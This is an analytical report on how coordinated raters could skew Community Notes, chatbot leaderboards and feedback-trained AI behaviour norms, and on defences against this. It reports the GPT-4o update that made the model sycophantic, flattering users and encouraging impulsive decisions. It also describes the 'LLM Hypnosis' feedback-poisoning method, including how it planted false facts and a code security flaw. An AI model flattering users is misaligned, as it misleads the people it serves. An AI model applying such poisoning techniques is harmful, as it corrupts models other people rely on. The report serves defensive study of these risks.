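A person has a different pseudonym on each website. Neither the issuer nor the websites can use the credential to link a person's accounts, even if they share records. But if X banned someone for manipulation, it could recognise the same credential when they tried to return. This comes close to the single permanent pseudonym that Friedman and Resnick wanted, and X wouldn't need to know anyone's name.

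Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single institution can decide who counts as a person online. But one person can then get a credential from each issuer. If X accepted five issuers and allowed one account per credential, two people could open ten accounts, which is enough for the attack Selvam and colleagues simulated.

### What is in use

The best-known personhood scheme is World ID, from a project co-founded by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. People enrol by having a device called the Orb photograph their face and irises. Adler and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, say their paper doesn't endorse World ID or any other scheme. They also mention a smaller government credential in British Columbia, Canada.

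World had announced six million sign-ups by July 2024 and has since focused on businesses. Dina (2026), in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, lists integrations with Zoom, Docusign, Okta and Tinder. In October 2026, World made its Zoom product available to all of Zoom's business customers. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, explains that the product compares the Orb's photograph with a live selfie and with the video from the call. The result is valid for 24 hours by default, and employers can extend this to 30 days.

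World now also offers to verify AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). An agent's credential can show that a real person is behind the agent, but not that this person read the note or chose the vote. A rating system meant to collect human judgement would have to check those things separately.

None of these deployments controls who can rate notes, so there is no direct evidence of how well they would protect a rating system.

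Regulators have resisted iris scanning. According to Torpey, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered the project to stop scanning in 2024 after finding its data collection excessive. A Kenyan court ordered it to delete biometric data in 2025, and the Philippine privacy authority told it to cease operations later that year. In both Kenya and the Philippines, the objection was that the project had obtained people's consent by paying them in its own cryptocurrency.

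A compulsory credential would also shut out many honest raters. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion lack an official digital identity for online transactions. If X required a credential, its pool would contain fewer people from poorer countries, and a random draw would reproduce that imbalance. A hostile government could also keep dissidents out by refusing them credentials.

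### Renting real people

Even a perfect check of personhood can't show who controls an account afterwards. The best evidence comes from Idena, a blockchain network that launched in 2019 and aimed to give each person one vote and an equal reward. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) describes how it worked and what went wrong.

Every one to three weeks, all of Idena's members had to solve six picture puzzles within the same two minutes. The puzzles kept out the bots of the time, and because everyone solved them at once, hardly anyone could maintain more than two or three accounts. Idena also locked up 20% of each account's earnings. After selling an account, the original owner could still withdraw this money, which would destroy the account's verified status, so buyers were wary.

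Operators got around this by paying members to keep solving the puzzles, rather than buying accounts. They took the members' secret keys and controlled their accounts. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of all accounts and the distribution of nearly half the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of all accounts. The members were real and mostly unique, as Idena had intended, but many no longer decided what their accounts did.

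Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman hold its tokens, so the paper is partly an insider's account of a failure. That makes its main finding more credible, since they had little reason to exaggerate it. However, Idena rewarded every verified account, so operators profited immediately from collecting them, whereas an operator who rented raters on X would have to pay them out of a campaign budget.

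Rewards on Idena were worth $2 to $14 per account for about half an hour's work. If people accepted similar sums every two weeks, one person would cost an attacker $26 to $182 over six months, compared with $18 for a prepaid phone plan. Requiring proof of personhood might therefore raise an attacker's costs by anywhere from less than half to a factor of ten. Even at the higher price, ten people would cost $1,820, which is cheap for an election campaign.

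Personhood checks do little against an attack that needs only ten accounts. They help more when combined with random selection, which can raise the number of accounts needed into the tens of thousands. Random selection is also safer if each account must belong to a different person, because an attacker can't gain a larger share of the pool just by buying more phone plans.

Frequent face checks would make it harder for a renter to hand over an account completely, but they would annoy honest volunteers, and the renter could still pass the check and then vote as instructed. Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that preventing people from acting like programmable bots is the same problem as preventing collusion. A personhood check can't solve it because the people involved are who they claim to be.

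### Panels drawn for a single question

A citizen panel does not use reputation. Its organisers draw members at random from a broad register, such as a list of residents, ask them to consider one question and then dissolve the panel. Nobody can gain influence over it by rating scam warnings for six months, because past activity doesn't make selection more likely or give a member extra weight.

A panel also draws on a much larger population than X's sample. Suppose a state has 10,000 agents among 200 million adults. A random panel of 100 would include at least one agent about 0.5% of the time, and a single agent could rarely change the result. X's pool is easier to infiltrate because people volunteer for it. All 10,000 agents could join, and they would make up nearly 1% of the raters.

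Randomly invited raters can still be a self-selected group if most of the people invited decline. Those who accept may be unusually political or have more free time, but an attacker still can't choose whom the organisers invite. Organisers can reduce the difference between those who accept and those who refuse by paying members for their time and replacing those who decline with people of similar age, region and background, but some of it will remain.

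A new panel has no rating history, so a bridging algorithm can't infer its members' viewpoints. The organisers could ask members about their politics or have them rate a set of older notes first. Members could lie either way, but a planted member wouldn't know in advance which question the panel would face and would have only a few days to build a false profile.

Panels would require too many people to be practical for routine notes. About 280 notes a day reach a final status on X, so giving each a panel of 100 would take 28,000 people a day, or more than 10 million a year. Panels are better suited to a few important questions that can wait weeks for an answer, such as those an AI developer might have about its behaviour norms.

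The people who run the panel remain a weak point. They choose the register, word the question and supply the background material, and a biased briefing would reach every member at once. An attacker could also bribe or threaten members once their names were known. Organisers can keep the names private until the decision and publish how the draw works so that others can check it, but members still have to trust whoever carries out the draw.

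### What a state with years to prepare would still face

Phone checks would hardly slow a state. Document checks might even favour it, since a government can issue genuine documents for people who don't exist. Adler and colleagues warn that a dishonest issuer could create fraudulent credentials. X could reject credentials from governments it distrusted, but that would also exclude those countries' honest citizens, including critics of those governments.

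Biometric checks would require the state to find a real person for each account, and random selection would require it to have many accounts. If only 100,000 honest contributors reliably answered X's requests, a state would need 25,000 accounts to supply a fifth of the answers. Six months of these accounts would cost $450,000 with phone plans, or about $4.6 million with people rented at the higher Idena price. A state could afford either, but it would have only about a 1% chance of taking five of the eight places on any particular note.

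The operation would be harder to keep secret. If each person who rented out an account had a 1 in 10,000 chance of going public in a given month, ten people would almost certainly keep the secret for six months. Among 25,000, we would expect about fifteen to talk. Their stories might not reveal who had hired them, but X would learn that somebody was renting accounts. Having years to prepare doesn't help keep the secret, because a longer operation gives people more time to talk.

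Given these figures, a state is unlikely to try to overwhelm the sample. It would do better to promote notes with too few sampled ratings for X to check, or to block accurate notes, which X's sampling rule doesn't prevent. Ten real people with ordinary accounts could do either, and they would pass any proof of personhood.

A fresh panel would block both routes for the questions it decided. A state willing to wait would then have more to gain from getting someone onto the staff that runs the draw or writes the briefing, much as Jia Tan became a maintainer of XZ Utils. Independent observers and a publicly checkable lottery would make this attack harder, though a slanted briefing could still look like an honest mistake.

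## What a successful slow attack would do to AI behaviour norms

No leading AI model is publicly known to take its behaviour norms from a continuous rating system. Developers have occasionally surveyed the public, and their own staff have decided which answers to act on. A slow attack on AI norms is therefore mainly a risk for possible future systems, although developers already train models on a steady flow of user ratings.

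### How public input reaches AI models today

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, to write AI behaviour norms with public help. They collected principles from a roughly representative sample of 1,000 American adults through Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's (Anthropic, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how the researchers turned the results into a "constitution", a written set of principles, and trained a language model to follow it. Participants could not farm reputation because they were recruited for a single exercise.

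CIP has since prototyped *Community Models*, a version for any group that wants to shape an open model. Members propose principles and vote on them through Polis. A group could in theory leave the vote open indefinitely, which would make it more like a continuous rating system.

OpenAI publishes its norms in a document called the Model Spec, which it revised in February 2025, partly in response to outside feedback (OpenAI, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey later that year in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to at least five sensitive prompts. An AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

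Researchers and an AI system turned these disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. In that review, it didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar division of power. Public feedback is one of several reasons for changing the Spec, any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. An attacker could try to mislead these people but couldn't outvote them.

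Some researchers want the public to have a more regular role. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026), written after a small conference on the subject at Berkeley that August, proposes building evaluations of AI models from public feedback. Such evaluations could influence the people who set norms, but wouldn't set them directly.

The only large-scale continuous crowd input comes from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers. OpenAI has used these ratings in training, so they can change a model's behaviour without anybody rewriting a norm.

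### Training on community feedback

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest published design to a norm-setting version of Community Notes. Three members of the team work on Community Notes at X. The design adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots. Normally, people compare answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

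Li and colleagues would use the ratings of the whole Community Notes crowd instead of a small group of paid raters, and call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. It has three steps:

1. A reward model learns to predict how various kinds of raters would rate a note.
2. The developer combines these predicted ratings into an expected note score, the i_n of the scoring formula.
3. The AI note writer receives that score as its reward, so it learns to write notes that people on both sides will probably support.

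The design is meant for notes, but Li and colleagues call Community Notes a potential foundation for "pluralistic AI alignment", meaning AI that reflects the values of many groups. A developer could apply the same steps to a chatbot's answers on contested subjects.

Li and colleagues warn that a note writer trained this way might become persuasive without being accurate, or settle on one bland style that offends nobody. They suggest rewarding some notes for being unusual. They also call for personhood checks, detection of coordinated raters and limits on each account's influence.

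*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) already uses a version of this training method to teach a model scientific taste, with citations as the community's feedback. However, the citations don't pass through a bridging algorithm, and the project doesn't concern behaviour norms.

### From skewed ratings to a changed model

Suppose a developer lets a permanent crowd decide by majority whether its model should write satire about religions. Honest raters favour allowing it by 52% to 48%. If attackers make up 5% of the pool and all vote against it, support falls to 0.95 × 52%, or 49.4%, and the rule changes.

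| Support among honest raters | Support with 5% attackers | Share of attackers needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 49.4% | 3.8% |
| 55% | 52.3% | 9.1% |
| 60% | 57.0% | 16.7% |
| 70% | 66.5% | 28.6% |

With 10,000 honest raters, an attacker would need about 526 accounts to make up 5% of the pool. At $3 a month each, keeping them for six months would cost about $9,500. Under a bridging algorithm, a norm that split two political camps 52 to 48 would fail without any attack, and one camp could veto even a far more popular norm.

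The effect of an attack is easier to notice if the developer's staff turn the crowd's ratings into a written rule, because anyone can read the new text and object. A reward model stores what it has learned in millions of numbers, so a developer can only discover a change by testing how it scores particular answers.

The reward model could also learn from attacks that fail. Suppose false accounts on both sides of the viewpoint line, like those Selvam and colleagues simulated, support a note but can't lift it over the threshold. On X, the attack ends there. In Li and colleagues' design, the reward model learns from ratings, so the false ratings could still train it to predict that both sides will like notes of that kind. It would then make the same prediction about new notes that no attacker had rated.

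Training can turn a small difference in votes into a large difference in behaviour. In a common form of the method, a setting called β controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. Suppose the model at first writes the satire half the time, and the reward model reproduces the vote exactly. After full training, the share of requests for which it writes the satire is

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/β)), where d = ln(support / opposition)

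With 52% support, d is 0.080. With 49.4%, it is −0.024.

| How the developer uses the vote | Satire written before the attack | Satire written after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training with β = 1 | 52% | 49% |
| Training with β = 0.1 | 69% | 44% |
| Training with β = 0.02 | 98% | 23% |
| Majority rule that the model always follows | 100% | 0% |

The attack moves the vote by 2.6 points in every row. But where the developer trains the model strongly on small differences in the vote, the model's behaviour changes by 75 points, which is nearly as abrupt as the change a written rule would produce.

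Finally, the model could influence the people who rate it later. Li and colleagues hope for a "virtuous cycle" in which ratings improve the AI and the AI serves the raters better, but skewed ratings would feed into the same cycle. If users got used to a model that refuses to write satire, support for allowing it among honest raters might slip from 52% to 49%. The model would then keep refusing even after every false account had gone. Nobody has measured this effect for behaviour norms, and some users might instead demand the satire back.

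### Rigged leaderboards

No known attack has followed this whole chain, but researchers have tested parts of it. The best figures on voting come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. Developers take the resulting public ranking seriously.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested an attack on an offline copy of the ranking, using about 1.7 million real votes. The attacker works out which model wrote each answer, then votes for the target whenever it appears. A simple program that looked at word choice could identify most models with more than 95% accuracy.

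Moving one of the top five models by a single place took fewer than 1,000 votes in six of eight cases and 3,125 in the hardest. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes, but because the website chooses the pairs at random, the attacker had to go through about 206,000 contests to cast them. Random pairing thus multiplied the work by about 66 but did not prevent the attack.

Without defences, the main expense was building the program that recognises the target, at about $440. Chatbot Arena did have defences, including bot detection, and added more after the researchers reported the problem. Its operators told the researchers they knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking.

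The researchers also tried to identify attackers by their unusual votes. This caught attackers who voted at random when the target was absent, but not those who copied the public ranking. Publishing a slightly false ranking exposed the copiers but also misled everyone else.

A second study, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), found that some strategies stopped working when the attacker couldn't identify the models in half of the contests, though others were less affected. Close rankings are fragile even without an attacker. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing a few votes can change which model comes first.

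The simulated attackers in these attacks cast many votes without first building up a reputation. The attacks are good evidence that a few thousand votes out of more than a million can decide a close contest, but weak evidence about systems that weight raters by their records.

### Poisoned feedback

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) also directly tested the next link, from ratings to a trained model, in *LLM Hypnosis*. They studied an attacker who can only write prompts and rate answers, like any other user. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin to choose between a true answer and a false one, and gives a thumbs-up when the false one appears.

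In one experiment, the attacker promoted the false claim that an invented animal called a wag lives in African jungles. The researchers trained a small model on 2,000 examples of feedback, 10% of them from the attacker. In multiple-choice tests, the model chose the false answer 51% of the time, up from 5%, or 65% of the time if the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to each prompt. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so an ordinary check of its abilities would have missed the attack.

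The number of false ratings mattered more than their share. For invented financial news, 100 false examples among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate from 34% to 73%. If this held for norms, an attacker would need far less than the 5% in the satire example.

The experiment's result probably doesn't hold for contested norms. The ordinary feedback in the experiment was about other subjects, so none of it contradicted the false news. Thousands of honest people would have opinions about religious satire, and their ratings would counteract the attacker's. The result applies better to an obscure norm that hardly anyone else rates, such as how a model describes one small company.

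The attack was also much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 2,000 false examples, it went back to its original answers about wags and financial news. With 5,000 false examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. A different training method also reduced the effect in multiple-choice tests to about 11%.

Computer code was the exception. After only 200 false examples, the model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting a model towards something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it a new fact. Behaviour norms are more like the code, since a model already knows how to refuse or accept a request. But the experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, far smaller than leading models, and companies may filter feedback in ways that outsiders can't test.

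### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it began to flatter people, agree with their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. User feedback helped to cause this change without any attacker, even though OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged such sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The sycophancy therefore can't be attributed to the ratings alone. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

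The tests before release didn't stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. The change was easy to notice because it was large and reached everyone within two days. If the same change had arrived in twelve monthly steps, users would have had no recent version to compare it with, and each step might have passed the same tests.

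### When honest raters change their minds

People change their moral views, and a system meant to follow those changes can't treat every change as an attack. Honest raters can also become stricter without changing their values.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, measured this using 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of AI models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of voters who said both answers were bad, instead of choosing a winner, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. This is probably because better models had raised everyone's expectations.

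A monitor that flagged a drift of one point a month would have flagged these honest voters. One way to avoid that is to ask people which of two rules they prefer, instead of whether each is acceptable. Chen and colleagues found no trend in how often the stronger model won during 2024, when most of the votes were cast. But the simulated leaderboard attackers rigged comparisons, so asking for comparisons protects against changing standards but not against false votes.

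A developer can also keep some reference questions unchanged for years. If support for all of them falls together, raters have probably become stricter, and the developer can subtract the common trend. When Chen and colleagues made a similar correction using votes on other unchanged models, the average drift fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

If support for one norm falls while results for the reference questions stay the same, the developer knows the change is specific to that norm but can't tell whether attackers caused it or the public changed its mind. For example, either would lower support for a norm on religious satire without affecting the other questions.

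### Checking the crowd against random samples

One remedy is to ask independent random samples of the public the same question, since a farmed reputation gives an attacker no extra influence there. The samples' answers should shift along with the crowd's ratings if public opinion has changed, and stay the same if an attacker has moved the ratings.

A single sample of the general public isn't enough, because volunteers differ from the public even when nobody is cheating. The developer has to track whether the gap between the crowd and the samples changes. Suppose that in January 55% of the crowd and 52% of a sample support a norm, and in June 50% of the crowd and 52% of a new sample do. The crowd has gone from three points above the sample to two points below it, a change of five points.

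With 1,000 people in each sample and opinion fairly evenly divided, chance alone can produce a difference between two samples of up to

1.96 × √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) = 0.044, or about 4.4 points,

in 95% of cases. A false drift of one point a month would exceed this margin after roughly five months.

Detection becomes more likely than not at five months, when the real change is five points and the test has about a 61% chance of detecting it. The chance reaches 80% after a little over six months. If the developer ran a sample every month and fitted a trend line through all of them, the chance at five months would rise to about 75%. A developer who checked twenty norms at once would also get about one false alarm each time, so a result that crosses the margin is a reason to investigate, not proof of an attack.

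The test would usually miss the attack in the satire example, because those attackers needed to lower support by only 2.6 points. Samples of about 2,850 people would give an even chance of detecting a difference that small, and samples of about 5,800 would give an 80% chance.

A developer can deal with this by requiring a larger difference before it changes a norm. If it abandoned an existing norm only when support fell below 45%, the attackers would need 13.5% of the pool instead of 3.8%. At one percentage point a month, moving support from 52% to 45% would take them seven months. By then, samples of 1,000 would have about an 88% chance of showing that the public hadn't changed its view.

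Random samples can't detect false opinions that people sincerely hold. If propaganda persuades the public, or the altered model changes its users' views, the samples will shift too. Comparing regular users with people who rarely use the model might reveal the model's influence, but the two groups may have disagreed from the start.

### Speed limits, human approval and rollback

A developer could also limit how fast a norm's recorded support can change. Real moral change is often slow. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021, an average of about 0.14 points a month. A limit of half a point a month wouldn't have delayed that change, though opinions about a new technology may move faster.

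The limit mainly serves to stop a sudden attack from doing most of its damage before the next sample. A patient attacker can stay below it. With the limit at half a point a month, going from 52% to 45% would take fourteen months, while the gap between the crowd and the samples would pass 4.4 points after about nine months.

Human approval adds a check that votes can't override. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt public suggestions for rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the most important rules are the hardest to change this way. But a reviewer has little reason to refuse a modest proposal that appears to have support from both political sides. The GPT-4o case also shows that staff may trust good numbers over their colleagues' doubts, though OpenAI has since said it will block a release over such doubts even when the numbers look good.

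Reviewers can judge a sentence in a rulebook more easily than a new version of a reward model. OpenAI publishes tests that compare its models' behaviour with the Model Spec. If skewed ratings changed a reward model but not the Spec, tests like these could reveal the mismatch. If the ratings changed the Spec, a model that followed the wrong rule would pass. Running the old tests on every new model would at least show which behaviour had changed, and when.

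OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o quickly because it knew which update was at fault and the last good version was a few days old. If a developer instead discovered a year-long attack, and two of that year's 24 rule changes depended on it, going back to the old rules would also throw out 22 legitimate changes.

It would be better to keep every rating with its date and account, then delete the attackers' ratings and recalculate the results. The developer would also have to recalculate rater reputations from the beginning, since the attack may have distorted them too, and then retrain the reward model and the chatbot. Retraining couldn't undo any effect that a year of using the altered chatbot had on users' opinions.

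All these safeguards delay real moral progress as well as attacks. If most people have come to see a rule as unjust, each month of sampling and review prolongs the harm the rule causes. A fast track for urgent reforms wouldn't help much, since attackers would call their own proposals urgent.

The delay does less harm when users don't have to wait for the official rule to change. The Model Spec separates hard rules from defaults, which users or developers can override. People who have changed their minds about a default can ask for the new behaviour straight away. That doesn't help people who are affected by other users' requests, such as believers who object to satire of their religion. Users can't override hard rules, so they have to wait for those to change, but hard rules mostly concern serious dangers, such as help with making a bomb, where a false change would do the most harm.

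### Croatian Wikipedia

Repair can be slow even with complete records and a working undo button. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes how a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian-language Wikipedia from at least 2011 to 2020. The group introduced far-right bias and false claims, and blocked or banned editors who objected.

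One article was about Jasenovac, a camp where Croatia's fascist government murdered prisoners during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave the estimates of Holocaust deniers as much weight as those of historians.

Wikipedia keeps the old versions of its articles, so any editor could have restored an accurate version within seconds. But the administrators decided which version stayed and who could edit. They also controlled the means of detecting their own misconduct. A few trusted users, called checkusers, can see technical data that reveals whether one person runs several accounts. A Wikipedia official told the researchers that a leading administrator had installed two friendly checkusers, and that one of them later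 fabricated data to try to clear the administrator's name.

The Serbian edition was about as old and faced similar nationalist pressure, but seems to have largely avoided capture. Kharazian and colleagues think its early openness helped. One of its founders recalled making people administrators after a month of editing and letting them appoint others after two. The Croatian edition gave these positions mainly to friends of the existing leaders and relied on private chats more than formal rules.

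Quick promotion, nearly the opposite of X's six-month wait, makes it easier for one hostile person to gain a position but harder for a small group to hold all of them. The evidence is limited to 15 interviews and a comparison of two main cases, so it can't establish that openness made the difference. It does suggest that a developer shouldn't let one small, self-selecting group run the ratings, the random samples and the investigation of suspicious accounts.

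Anyone who could read two languages could see how Croatian Wikipedia differed from other editions, yet for years nobody with enough authority acted on it. Smallbones (2021), in *Croatian Wikipedia*, dates the first complaints by editors to about 2007 and the first news stories to 2010. The wider Wikipedia community banned the group's leader, known as Kubura, in November 2020. One editor involved in the case said Kubura had run an "army of socks", meaning fake accounts.

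In June 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation published an outside expert's report on the affair. By then, volunteers were rewriting articles and editors who had left were coming back. The report warned that the banned administrators might return under new names and take over again. It recommended that the Croatian edition choose its administrators jointly with the related editions, so that a small local group could no longer appoint its own members. Smallbones guessed in a comment below the article that, with such a report as a model, the next case might take three or four years to resolve instead of ten.
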